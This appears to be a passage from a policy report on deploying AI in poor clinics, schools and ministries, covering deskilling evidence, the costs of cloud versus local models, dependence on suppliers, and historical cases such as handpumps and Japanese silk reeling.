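People may also lose abilities they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, and the doctors used it for some patients but not others. Among patients examined without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and the doctors' workload rose over the same period, so the AI may not be the only cause. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to investigate whether AI Consult erodes clinicians' skills.

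Two experiments help explain how dependence arises. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that a tool that improves doctors' average results can also lead them to accept its mistakes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on an AI tool did well at the task even when they put little thought into it. After losing access to the tool, people who had stayed involved in the work did substantially better than those who had not.

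Penda's clinicians may have learned from AI Consult. During the first study, the share of visits with an initial red warning from the tool fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who saw the warnings. They may have become better at diagnosis, or only better at writing down the details the tool checks for. Testing them without the tool would show which explanation is right.

Loss of skill matters more for a clinic with a poor connection than for one in a rich city, because its staff have to work without the tool more often. In the previous section's example, the cloud model did slightly better than the offline one, assuming that staff working alone were right 70 percent of the time. If reliance on the tool cut this to 64 percent, both options would be right 83.6 percent of the time. A clinic can guard against this loss of skill by asking staff to write down their own diagnosis before they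 see the tool's advice, as the health workers in Kano did.

### The missing trial

No published trial has randomly assigned a small model and a frontier model across the same set of institutions. The trials above compare one AI system with no AI or with a book. Comparing a small model's results in Malawi with a large one's in Nairobi can't show how much of the difference comes from the model, because the patients, staff, tasks and outcomes also differ.

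The trial would need three groups of clinics. One would carry on as before, one would use a small model adapted to its language and tasks, and one would use a current frontier model with the same screens and local guidelines. Half the clinics in each group would also get the kind of coaching Penda gave its staff. As the Kano study showed, researchers should judge the results by laboratory tests or physicians' examinations of the patients, not only by reading notes. At the end, they should also test staff without the tool.

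Such a trial would have to be large. To distinguish 60 percent of patients correctly treated from 65 percent, it would need about 1,500 patients in each group if patients were independent of one another. But patients of the same clinic tend to get similar care. With 50 patients from each clinic and a correlation of 0.05 within clinics, each group would need about 5,000 patients, or 100 clinics. Three groups would need 300 clinics, and testing whether coaching changes the gap between the models would take several times as many. Horizon1000, the programme by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, plans to reach 1,000 clinics, so a trial on this scale is feasible, though OpenAI would have an interest in the result.

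If the frontier model did much better than the small one in clinics without coaching, but the gap was smaller in coached clinics, that would mean good organisation can replace some of a model's capability. If coached clinics gained most from the frontier model, Toyama's account would fit the results better, and a health ministry with a fixed budget would do well to pay for coaches first.

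## What each choice costs, and how far it ties an institution to a supplier

A health ministry has to pay for and maintain whichever kind of model it chooses. Total cost of ownership is everything a tool costs over its life, including setup, power, staff time, repair and replacement. How an institution covers these costs also affects its dependence, meaning its inability to keep working or change course without a particular outside supplier or donor. For example, a clinic that can run a tool only while a charity pays for repairs depends on the charity.

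### What goes into the total

A clinic has to pay for an AI tool before any patient benefits, because someone has to adapt it to local guidelines, connect it to the clinic's records, test it on local cases and train the staff. Then the clinic needs phones or computers, electricity, an internet connection, a technician when something breaks, and either a subscription to a model or a machine to run one. It has to test the tool again whenever the model or the guidelines change, and eventually move its records to another system.

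Ravindran and colleagues also count the costs of retraining the model and of being locked in to one vendor. They want buyers to add up spending from the first design until the system is retired, and report that 56 percent of organisations don't do this before committing to large AI workloads.

Model fees may be a very small part of the total cost. The Horizon1000 programme has a budget of about $50,000 for each clinic and the community around it. At late-2026 prices, a text-based assistant for a clinic with 40 consultations a day could cost about $120 a year in model fees.

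### A server or a service

That estimate assumes 300 working days, so 12,000 consultations a year. For each one, the clinic sends the model 2,500 tokens of notes and guidelines and gets back 500 tokens of advice. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, lists GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, at $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. Each consultation therefore costs one cent, half for the tokens sent and half for those received.

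The clinic could instead buy a server and run an open-weight model on it. Suppose the server costs $6,000, lasts four years and needs $2,000 of upkeep a year. It then costs $3,500 a year, which is what the service would charge for 350,000 consultations at one cent each. About 30 clinics of this size would have to share a server before it became cheaper than the service.

These figures are realistic for late 2026. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) gives a starting price of $4,999 for a desktop AI computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about $1,000 for a backup battery and network equipment. A machine that draws 150 watts day and night uses about 1,300 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $260 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the upkeep money, about $145 a month, has to cover a technician and replacement parts. Upkeep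 costs more than the machine, so even a donated server would need to handle 200,000 consultations a year to cost less than the service, which is still the volume of about 17 clinics.

The result depends heavily on which commercial model the clinic would otherwise use.

| Commercial model | Price per million tokens, sent / received | Clinic's annual bill | Clinics that must share a server for it to pay |
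|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6 | 584 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $60 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $120 | 30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $480 | 8 |

A single server could not serve 584 clinics. If it writes 50 tokens a second and answers one question at a time, each answer takes ten seconds, and the server can handle at most 864,000 consultations in 300 eight-hour days, enough for 72 clinics. Software that answers several questions at once would raise the limit, but clinics also need spare capacity for busy mornings.

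The last row is too favourable to the server, because a $6,000 machine cannot run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. It could run gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that needs 16 gigabytes of memory. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (2026), other companies host the same model for $0.075 per million tokens sent and $0.30 per million received. At those prices the clinic would pay about $4 a year, compared with $3,500 a year to run the model on its own server.

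Reasoning, by contrast, raises the price of each consultation, because companies charge for the tokens a model writes while it works out an answer. If GPT-6.2 Sol writes 4,000 of these tokens per consultation, the price rises from one cent to five. Six clinics would then be enough to justify a server, provided its model could do the same work without the extra tokens.

Sharing also removes the main advantage of a local server for most of the clinics. The one that houses it can keep working when the internet fails, but the other 29 lose access when the network connecting them to it fails. A clinic that buys its own server pays $3,380 a year more than it would for the service, or 28 cents more per consultation, for advice that doesn't depend on a connection. That may be good value for a remote clinic with no signal, though such a clinic may also lack the electricity to run a server. A 150-watt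 machine running all day and night uses 3.6 kilowatt-hours, which takes about a kilowatt of solar panels and a battery that lasts the night.

Small models can run on phones that nurses already carry, with no server to pay for, so most of the cost is the team that maintains the application. If that team costs $100,000 a year, each clinic pays $100 a year when 1,000 clinics share the cost and $2,000 when 50 do. An application that uses a commercial model needs a similar team, so the cost to each institution depends mostly on how many institutions use the same tool, and less on the size of the model.

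### Dearer machines and cheaper services

During 2026, hardware became more expensive, while services became cheaper on average. Data centres compete with desktop computers for the same memory chips. Nvidia launched its DGX Spark desktop computer at $3,999 in October 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported a later rise to $4,699. Funk (2026) reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* that the version now starting at $4,999 has half the original memory. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) describes the same trend in other brands. Ordinary laptops also became more expensive. Fortune (2026) found that the price of Apple's budget laptop rose from $599 to $699 within a week in June.

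Larger institutions face the same problem. Nvidia's biggest customers expect to pay over 15 percent more for AI servers from early 2027, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026).

The average price customers paid for model use fell 39 percent between October and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That average weights each model by its use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. If the server cost 20 percent more and the service half as much, 64 clinics would have to share the server instead of 30.

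### Data costs for teachers in Sierra Leone

A service also needs a connection, which the user often pays for. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, measured this cost for the Sierra Leonean teachers who asked a chatbot questions over WhatsApp. They sent a sample of the teachers' questions to Google's local search page, using a browser set up to imitate a cheap phone in Freetown, then opened the top results and recorded how much data each page used.

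An average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, and an average chatbot reply used 0.8. At about $1.01 a gigabyte for mobile data, a thousand web pages cost $2.41. A thousand chatbot replies cost $0.30, almost all of it OpenAI's fee. The same replies would have cost $30.70 in early 2022 and $2.38 in 2023, so the chatbot became much cheaper than the web only in 2024.

A teacher who opens 100 web pages a year spends 24 cents on data. Receiving 100 chatbot replies instead uses less than a hundredth of a cent's worth, and the project that runs the chatbot pays OpenAI about three cents for them. These amounts are tiny, and the time saved probably matters more to the teacher. At 50 kilobits a second, a typical speed on a weak signal, the average web page takes nearly seven minutes to load, while a chatbot reply takes a fraction of a second.

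Part of the chatbot's advantage comes from how people build websites. Sierra Leone's education ministry had lesson plans and syllabuses online, which made up 1.6 percent of the search results. Of those results, 92 percent were files laid out for printing, some over a hundred pages long. If the ministry published the same material as plain text, teachers could download it almost as cheaply as a chatbot reply. They would still have to find the right passage, which the chatbot does for them.

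Occasional users also cost a project far less when it pays for each question instead of buying subscriptions. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), an earlier account of the same chatbot, notes that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to 52 percent of Sierra Leone's monthly income per person. The average teacher asked 8.4 questions a month, which cost the project a quarter of a cent at 2024 prices. Half the teachers asked no more than about three questions a month, and only about a quarter of them were still active in the 17th month. At this level of use, each teacher's hours of training must have cost more than the model.

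### Handpumps and village repair

Village handpumps are the most thorough historical test of tools designed for local repair. In the 1960s and early 1970s, drilling teams sank boreholes in thousands of Indian villages and fitted many of them with cast-iron pumps. These copied American and European designs meant for a single farm, but in a village hundreds of people might use one pump every day. Surveyors in the mid-1970s found about three-quarters of the pumps out of order.

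Mechanics in the state of Maharashtra had already built a stronger steel pump. The Indian government and UNICEF worked with engineers to develop it into the India Mark II, which can lift water from about 50 metres. Any manufacturer could use the published specification, so factories competed on price. By the mid-1990s they had made about five million pumps.

The Mark II pump rarely breaks, but villagers cannot easily repair it. When a seal at the bottom wears out, a crew has to bring lifting equipment and pull up the whole column of steel pipe. The state of Tamil Nadu therefore divided the work among district teams with trucks, local mechanics, and village caretakers, who greased and tightened the pump.

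Engineers developed the Afridev pump in Malawi and Kenya in the 1980s to make the district team unnecessary. A villager can open the pump with a single spanner and pull the worn parts up through its wide plastic pipe. Its designers called the principle "village-level operation and maintenance". The Afridev was a nearly pure example of appropriate technology, and several African governments adopted it as a standard pump.

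Many pumps still stopped working. In 2009 the Rural Water Supply Network, an international group of water specialists, estimated that about 36 percent of handpumps in sub-Saharan Africa were broken. In 2019 Tim Foster and colleagues reviewed later surveys and estimated that about one in four were broken. The figures cover several kinds of pump and come from different countries, so they don't prove that the situation improved or that one design failed more often than another.

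In an earlier study of about 25,000 water points in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Uganda, Foster found that pumps were more likely to be broken if they were old, far from the district capital, or in villages that did not collect fees. Acidic groundwater also corrodes steel pipes. Easy repair does not help when a borehole runs dry, and a villager who can change a seal still has to buy one. If a district has 200 pumps that each need $10 of parts a year, a shop that keeps a fifth of the price earns $400 a year from them, which is not enough to stay open.

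A different approach worked better in Kitui, a dry county in Kenya. Researchers from Oxford University fitted pump handles with transmitters that reported by text message how much each pump was used. When use of a pump suddenly stopped, a local maintenance team went to it. The average repair time fell from about 27 days to under three. Villagers no longer had to repair the pumps themselves, but they depended on a nearby team with enough pumps to justify its wages.

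### Spare parts for a small model

A model's parameters do not wear out, and anyone who has a copy can make another for free. But the things around the model change, and the institution needs a way to deal with each change.

| What changes | What goes wrong | What the institution needs |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's operating system | The application stops installing or opening | The source code and the developer's account |
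| A treatment guideline or syllabus | The advice goes out of date | Reference documents it can edit, or new training examples |
| The patients, crops or cameras | The model makes more mistakes | Recent local cases with correct answers |
| Software with a known security flaw | Intruders can read records | Someone who installs updates |
| A worn-out battery | The tool is off for part of the day | Money and a shop that sells batteries |

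Google requires developers to keep updating Android applications for recent versions of the system. If they don't, new users with newer phones may no longer find an application in Google's store, even if it still works on old phones.

Security updates have also become more urgent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how, in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. An unattended server in a district hospital is more exposed than it was a few years ago. A commercial supplier patches its own servers, but the hospital still has to update its computers.

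When a pump breaks, no water comes out, but a model with outdated information gives answers that sound as confident as before, so a clinic can use it for months without noticing. The equivalent of the transmitter in a pump handle would be a set of local cases that someone runs through the model every few months and a log of how often staff overrule it.

Computing is usually the cheap part of retraining, and the researchers who built TharuChat paid little or nothing for it. Preparing the examples takes much more work. If a new malaria guideline affects 3,000 training examples and a nurse needs five minutes to correct each one, the corrections take 250 hours and cost $2,000 at $8 an hour.

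Someone has to pay for a model's upkeep after the donor leaves. If a model costs $200,000 to build and $40,000 a year to maintain, upkeep comes to $400,000 over ten years. A donor who pays only to build it covers a third of the ten-year total, and the ministry may not discover this until the project ends.

Donors can also withdraw funding without warning. FEWS NET, a famine early-warning system that the United States had funded since the 1980s, went offline in January 2025 when the US government froze foreign aid, and it resumed only partially later that year. Aid agencies and governments in several of the poorest countries had relied on its forecasts. The software alone could not have replaced FEWS NET, which also employed analysts who collected prices, harvest reports and weather data.

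The World Bank wants governments to fund AI as a continuing operation. In practice this means an annual budget line, which is harder to obtain than a grant. Ravindran and colleagues propose shared infrastructure that would resemble the Kenyan repair team. They also want essential services to be able to run without AI, so that a clinic can continue if nobody pays for the next update.

### Three ways to run a model

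An institution can pay for access to a company's own model, run an open-weight model on rented machines, or run one on machines it owns. These options differ in cost, in how they fail, and in how they do on the five tests of control in an earlier section.

| | Paid service | Open-weight model, rented machines | Open-weight model, own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost for 12,000 consultations | $120 with GPT-6.2 Sol | $4 with gpt-oss-20b | $3,500 |
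| Supplier raises the price | Pay, or change models | Move the same model to another host | No effect until the machine needs replacing |
| Supplier withdraws the model | Change models and test again | Move the same model to another host | The model keeps working |
| Supplier refuses the country | Service ends | Find a host that accepts the country | The model keeps working |
| Machine breaks | Supplier repairs it | Host repairs it | Institution repairs it |

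Renting costs the least in this table and doesn't tie an institution to one model supplier. But hosts may run different versions of the same model. Some use more heavily rounded parameters to save memory, so an institution that changes hosts still needs to check a few cases.

Rented open-weight models also change price more often than closed ones. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 price changes over 90 days on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models, and 97 percent of them involved open-weight models. Nearly half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6 percent of closed ones, probably because several hosts compete to offer the same open model, while a closed model usually has one seller. In November 2026 the listed price of gpt-oss-20b more than doubled overnight, which would have raised the example clinic's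 annual bill from $1.68 to $4.05.

The strongest open models are far too large for a clinic to run on its own hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to NeuronFeed it needs at least eight machines with eight graphics chips each. Ravindran and colleagues put the price of an Nvidia H100 chip in India at up to $40,000. At that price, 64 of them would cost about $2.6 million. Only rich institutions can therefore run a large model on their own hardware. Others can run a small open model themselves or rent a large one.

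### Price changes and withdrawn models

Suppliers have changed prices in both directions. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million tokens sent and $6 per million received, then cut this to $0.20 and $1.20 at the end of July. On 1 December 2026 Google doubled the price of its Gemini 4 Argon model from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20, as Google Cloud had announced in advance. This increase would raise the clinic's bill from $120 to $240 a year, which it could probably afford. A ministry that pays for 1,000 clinics would have to find another $120,000 in the middle of its financial year.

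Google lets developers use some models for free but uses what they send to improve its products, which it doesn't do with data from paying customers. A clinic that uses the free version to save $120 might therefore give Google its patients' notes for this purpose.

Suppliers also withdraw models, sometimes quickly. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July 2025, less than five months after its release. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days because so many people complained, then removed it again in February 2026. GitHub retired GitHub Models, its service for using many companies' models through one account, and Willison found out when one of his automated programs failed.

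Replacing a withdrawn model is technically easy if an institution has kept its own instructions and documents. The Sierra Leonean chatbot has changed from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the newer GPT-4o mini, and teachers could keep using the same WhatsApp contact. But a clinic should test the replacement before relying on it. If a clinician needs four minutes to grade each of 300 answers, the test takes 20 hours and costs $200 at $10 an hour, which is more than the annual fee for the model. Thirty clinics sharing the test would each pay less than $7.

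The company that carries a tool's messages can also block the tool. In October 2025 Meta announced that, from 15 January 2026, companies could no longer use WhatsApp's business service to offer general-purpose AI assistants. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from WhatsApp, where it said more than 50 million people had used it. Meta still allowed businesses to use AI for tasks such as customer service, but it kept the right to decide which assistants broke the rule. Competition authorities in Europe objected. Many tools that reach poor users, including the Sierra Leonean chatbot, depend on WhatsApp, and running an open model on an institution's own server would not protect them from a decision like this.

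### Refused countries and selected customers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, which leave out places such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned by companies from places it does not serve, such as China. A clinic in Zambia owned by a Chinese mining company could therefore lose access, even though Anthropic serves Zambia.

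Sanctions can have the same effect on other services. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other tools at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara, which had broken no Indian law, went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A village clinic is unlikely to be sanctioned, but it could not afford the lawyers that a refiner can. The risk is greater for the health ministry of a country with hostile relations with the United States or Europe, because one decision could affect every clinic.

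Companies have also kept their strongest models for selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The partners it named, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were American. Hospitals benefited only indirectly, when those partners repaired software that hospitals also use. By November anybody in a supported country could buy access to a strong Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, for $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. The wait mattered little for advice on a fever or a lesson plan, but a delay of a few months could matter a great deal for defending a hospital's computers, because attackers may have similar tools by then.

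### The supply of open models

An institution with an open-weight model can keep using it if the supplier withdraws it, but will still need newer models from time to time. The World Bank warns that the supply of new open-weight models may shrink, and gives year-by-year figures for the open share of notable new models.

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
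| Open share of notable models | 56% | 53% | 45% | 50% | 39% | 40% |

The Bank calls the decline steady, but the share of open models rose in 2023 and hardly moved in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the source of the Bank's data, counts 50 notable models in 2020, 119 in 2023 and 95 in 2025. The number of open ones therefore rose from about 28 to about 60 and then fell to about 38. Epoch AI researchers choose which models are notable, so the list is not a census. It also dates from February 2026, so it leaves out nearly all of this year's releases.

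The Bank explains the decline by arguing that a company publishes a technology when it gains more from extra sales of its other products than it loses by giving the technology away. As models themselves become more profitable, fewer companies benefit from publishing them. Training costs are also rising, and leading researchers are moving to companies that mostly keep their models closed.

The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October with its parameters following in November, scored 55 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for the top model, Claude Opus 5.5. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* argues that Meta's move to a closed model did little harm to the supply of open models.

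*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads of 851,000 open models and found that the share going to models from Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen steeply since 2022, while the share going to those from Chinese companies and independent developers had grown. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* finds that developers build more fine-tuned models on Alibaba's Qwen than on any other family. A ministry that avoids American suppliers by using open models may therefore come to rely on a single Chinese company's next release.

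How much this matters depends on the task. The World Bank worries most about fraud detection and defence against cyberattacks, where criminals keep getting better tools and an old model soon becomes less effective. Sorting letters or reading a photograph of a cassava leaf changes much more slowly. An institution that does this kind of work could use a model from 2026 for many years if it maintained the software around it.

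### The contractor who built it

A small model built for one institution can tie that institution more closely to its supplier than a large commercial model would. Thousands of programmers know how to write instructions for a popular commercial model, but perhaps only the small company that built the custom model knows how it cleaned the institution's records, which examples it removed and why it chose the score that triggers a warning. If that company closes or its chief engineer leaves, the model may keep working, but nobody can safely change it.

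The contractor can also raise its price. Suppose retraining the model costs the original contractor $20,000, while a new contractor would have to start again for $80,000. The original contractor can charge almost $80,000 before the institution has a reason to leave. An institution that avoids a foreign cloud company and its monthly fee may still have less choice than that company's customers, who can compare several suppliers with public prices.

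Even in a rich country, an institution can stay tied to a supplier for years. Fujitsu built and ran the British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, whose errors contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions of people who ran local branches. The Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's contract for years after the errors became public, because moving thousands of branches to another system was slow and expensive. Horizon is not an AI system, but a small institution would be similarly dependent on the supplier of a custom-built model that nobody else can maintain.

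A contract can reduce the risk if the institution negotiates before it pays. The institution should own the model, the training examples, the code, the test cases, the passwords and the developer accounts. The files it receives may be incomplete, so a sensible buyer would hold back part of the fee until an independent engineer has rebuilt the model from the files alone and got about the same score on the test cases. If the engineer needs five days at $200 a day, the check costs $1,000, far less than the $60,000 difference between retraining the model and starting again.

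## Whether institutions that start with simpler tools move on to better ones

An institution that owns its files can leave its contractor and still be using the same tool ten years later. Schumacher's followers expected simple tools to be a first step towards better ones, while Emmanuel feared that poor countries would never get past them. There are historical examples of both outcomes.

### Steps and traps

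Staff who use a simple tool can learn habits they would need for a better one. A clinic that screens coughs with a phone application has to list the patients the application flags, send them for laboratory tests and compare the results, and it would have to do the same to use a more capable system safely. A cheaper tool also leaves money for an upgrade. A clinic that pays $1,000 a year instead of $5,000 for the leading system could save $12,000 toward a better one in three years. Demand can grow too, because a farmer who gets a useful answer about maize may come back with a question about loans, and more callers help to justify a better service.

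Whether these gains lead to better tools depends on who keeps them. A workshop owner can invest last year's savings, but a public clinic often has to return unspent money to the treasury.

The cost of switching tools tends to grow because every year adds more records to convert. Suppose a better system would bring a clinic $3,000 more benefit a year, but retraining staff and converting records would cost $8,000. The switch would pay for itself in two years and eight months, so a manager with a two-year posting will probably keep the old tool. Money already spent should not affect the choice, but the official who approved the first purchase may not want to call it outdated.

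A supplier with a guaranteed customer has a strong reason to lobby against replacing its product. People can also come to expect less. If a screener finds 88 of every 100 sick patients, its users rarely hear about the other 12. A minister who has announced that every clinic "has AI" will struggle to get money for a better tool.

### Silk reeling in Japan

In Japanese silk reeling, simple machines led to better ones. To reel silk into thread, a worker softens cocoons in hot water, finds the loose ends, joins four or five filaments and winds them onto a reel. When Japan opened its ports to foreign trade in 1859, workers turned the reels by hand and the thread was uneven. Machine-reeled silk sold for about 40 percent more, according to Ma's *Between Cottage and Factory*, which compares the Chinese and Japanese industries.

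In 1872 the Japanese government opened a model factory at Tomioka with French machinery, steam power and 300 reeling basins. *Silk-reeling Technology and Female Labour* (Nakamura and Molteni 1994) puts the cost at 198,572 yen, or about 660 yen a basin. The factory lost money, and the government later sold it for less than it had cost. The Ono Company did no better with the Italian-type machines it started using at its Miyamada works the same year. *小野組深山田製糸場の経営*, Hideko Nakamura's study of the works' management, attributes the low output and high costs to workers' lack of skill with the machines. Unstable cocoon supplies added to the problem.

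Farmers who set up mills in Nagano, in central Japan, could not afford to copy the Tomioka mill, so they rebuilt its machines from local materials. Wada Hide, a samurai's daughter who had trained at Tomioka, visited a new 50-basin mill in 1874 and wrote in her diary, "Copper, iron, and brass had become wood." The next year nine small reelers opened a 100-basin mill in Nagano's Suwa district. They used wooden machines in wooden buildings, drove the reels with water and used steam only to heat the basins. They also replaced metal basins with ceramic ones, which cost less and did not dull the silk. Other mills across Japan copied the design. Thread from these mills was worse than Tomioka's, but by 1894 Japan was producing more machine-reeled silk than hand-reeled silk.

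The cheap mills benefited a good deal from the expensive one, Tomioka. Wada and 15 other women who had learned to reel there taught the rest of the workers at the 1874 mill. The government lost money on Tomioka, but the factory trained people for the whole industry.

Most Suwa mills were too small to fill an export order, so groups of ten to twenty formed cooperatives. Members checked each other's silk, sold it under one label and borrowed together to buy cocoons. In 1895 the Katakura family, whose silk was better than most, left the largest cooperative and opened a 360-basin factory to keep the full price premium. China lifted its limits on private factories soon afterwards, and new mills in Shanghai began to export good machine-reeled silk. Ma describes Japan's move to larger factories as a response to this competition.

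Japan's silk mills were slow to upgrade their machines. In 1905, 68.5 percent of the country's reeling machines were still all wood and 4.1 percent were all iron. Until about 1900, a Japanese reeler produced roughly half as much silk a year as an Italian or French one. Mill owners saw little reason to buy a device that added new filaments automatically when young women did this by hand for low wages. After 1900, owners installed machines with three spools per worker and then four, and by 1911 more than half of all machines had four. By 1910, Japan was the world's largest exporter of raw silk.

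Nakamura and Molteni show how much of this depended on the workers. In a 1901 survey of Nagano mills, two-thirds of the workers were under 20. Under a typical contract, the family received a few yen in advance and could owe up to twenty times that sum if their daughter left early. Low wages helped owners save for better machines but also gave them less reason to buy them.

### Where cheap machines did not improve

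Guangdong, in southern China, started in much the same way. Chen Qiyuan, a trader who had seen French-style mills in Vietnam, opened one in his home county in 1874. He built his machines mostly from wood and bamboo instead of iron and powered them with foot treadles instead of steam. They cost about a fifth as much as those in Shanghai, and other mill owners soon copied them. Shanghai's first mills used unmodified European equipment and grew slowly, partly because local merchants and officials obstructed their supply of cocoons. Ma gives the exports of machine-reeled silk from each region, shown here as yearly averages.

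| Period | Japan (tonnes) | Guangdong (tonnes) | Shanghai area (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 728 | 360 | Very little |
| 1890s | 2,358 | 1,349 | 484 |
| 1900s | 5,344 | 2,097 | 834 |
| 1910s | 11,825 | 2,206 | 1,609 |
| 1920s | 23,989 | 2,877 | 2,306 |

Until the 1890s, Japan and Guangdong grew at a similar pace. Then Guangdong's growth slowed, and its mills kept an outdated French method of twisting the thread. Both regions sold on the same world market, so competition alone cannot explain why Japan upgraded. Ma thinks the way each region learned made a lasting difference. Chen had copied machines that were probably copies themselves, while Japan's government and firms worked directly with French and Italian equipment. Mill owners in Guangdong also had less security. Officials closed every mill in Chen's county in 1881 after hand weavers rioted.

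Japanese cotton weavers moved on from simpler looms in some places and not in others, according to *Selective Technology Choice, Adaptations, and Industrial Development* (Hashino and Otsuka 2022). In the late 1890s an imported power loom cost 400 to 6,000 yen, while Japanese inventors such as Sakichi Toyoda built looms of wood and iron for 30 to 40 yen. Weavers in Shizuoka prefecture, who made plain, wide cloth for export, adopted foot-operated looms and then power looms, mostly the cheap Japanese ones, and their output kept growing. Weavers in Saitama prefecture, who made narrow cloth for Japanese customers, kept their handlooms longer, and their output stagnated after 1910.

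The comparison is imperfect because plain cloth is the easiest kind to weave on a power loom. Hashino and Otsuka do not claim that the choice of technology caused the growth. For some Saitama farmers, weaving was a sideline, like the hand spinning that Sen criticised, and it may never have earned them enough to buy a better loom.

Japan's cotton spinners imported their machines instead of building simpler ones. At first they mostly used mules, an older type of spinning machine, but they soon switched to newer ring-spinning machines from Britain. These were fast but broke thread made from short fibres, the cheapest cotton in Asia, so the mills hired many women to sort and blend short fibres with longer ones. Ring machines rose from 4 percent of Japan's spindles in 1883 to 65 percent in 1890, and Japan went on to outsell India in Asian yarn markets. Unlike the silk reelers, who adapted their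 machines, the spinners adapted the work to the machine. Both industries used cheap labour and later bought labour-saving equipment.

### India's reserved products

In 1967 India began to reserve certain products for small manufacturers to create jobs. The list grew from 47 products to more than 1,000 by 1996. From 1999 a firm counted as small if its plant and machinery had cost no more than 10 million rupees. A firm with machinery that had cost 9.5 million rupees would cross the limit if it bought another machine for 1 million. It then had to give up the reserved product or get a licence that froze its output. Larger firms could enter the market only if they promised to export most of what they made.

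The government began removing products from the list in large numbers in 1997 and removed the last in 2015. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) used the different removal dates to measure the policy's effect. It analysed data on at least 30,000 factories a year from 2000 to 2007, about a quarter of which made a reserved product at the start. It compared changes at factories that made a product removed from the list with changes at other factories over the same years.

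| Type of factory | Change in employment after the product came off the list |
|---|---|
| Began making the product afterwards | 7.7% higher |
| Already made the product | 2.1% lower |
| Machinery below the investment limit | 4.1% lower |
| Machinery above the investment limit | About 5% higher |

Factories that started making the product produced 26 percent more and paid 7 percent higher wages. Among factories that already made it, those just under the investment limit increased their investment most, which suggests that the limit had held them back. The smallest and oldest factories lost the most jobs.

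Martin and colleagues estimated the net effect by comparing districts. In the average district, products removed from the list between 2000 and 2007 had provided 7.6 percent of factory jobs in 2000. Employment there grew about 6 percent more than it would have without the change. They found no significant effect on employment in informal workshops, so there is no sign that the reform pushed workers into worse jobs.

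Some of the 6 percent gain in jobs may have come from other districts. Output grew more slowly in districts whose neighbours had more products come off the list, and employment may have too. If the estimate for employment is right, the national gain would be nearer 2.5 percent, but that estimate is very imprecise. Jobs are also an indirect measure of better technology. Investment by firms near the limit is more direct evidence that the rule had discouraged them from upgrading.

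The silk reelers and India's small manufacturers both started with cheap equipment. A reeler who made better thread got a higher price from foreign buyers and could build as large a mill as he could finance, but an Indian manufacturer who bought better machines could lose the right to expand, or even to make the product. Indian customers also had few other sellers to turn to before the country opened to imports in the 1990s.

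A village clinic has almost none of the reelers' incentives to upgrade. Its patients cannot pay more for a better diagnosis, it rarely has a competitor, and its budget does not grow when its results improve. Whoever funds the clinic therefore has to provide both the pressure and the money.

### Skipping a stage

Countries can sometimes skip the earlier stage. In 2000 Kenya had about 300,000 landlines for some 31 million people, and most Kenyans' first telephone was a mobile. They could skip landlines because a mobile network does the same job without a wire to each house. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is harder to skip, because many industries use it and each has to reorganise its work around it. The World Bank classes AI as a general-purpose technology and holds that countries need the basics, such as electricity and internet access, before they can adopt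 AI, let alone adapt or advance it.

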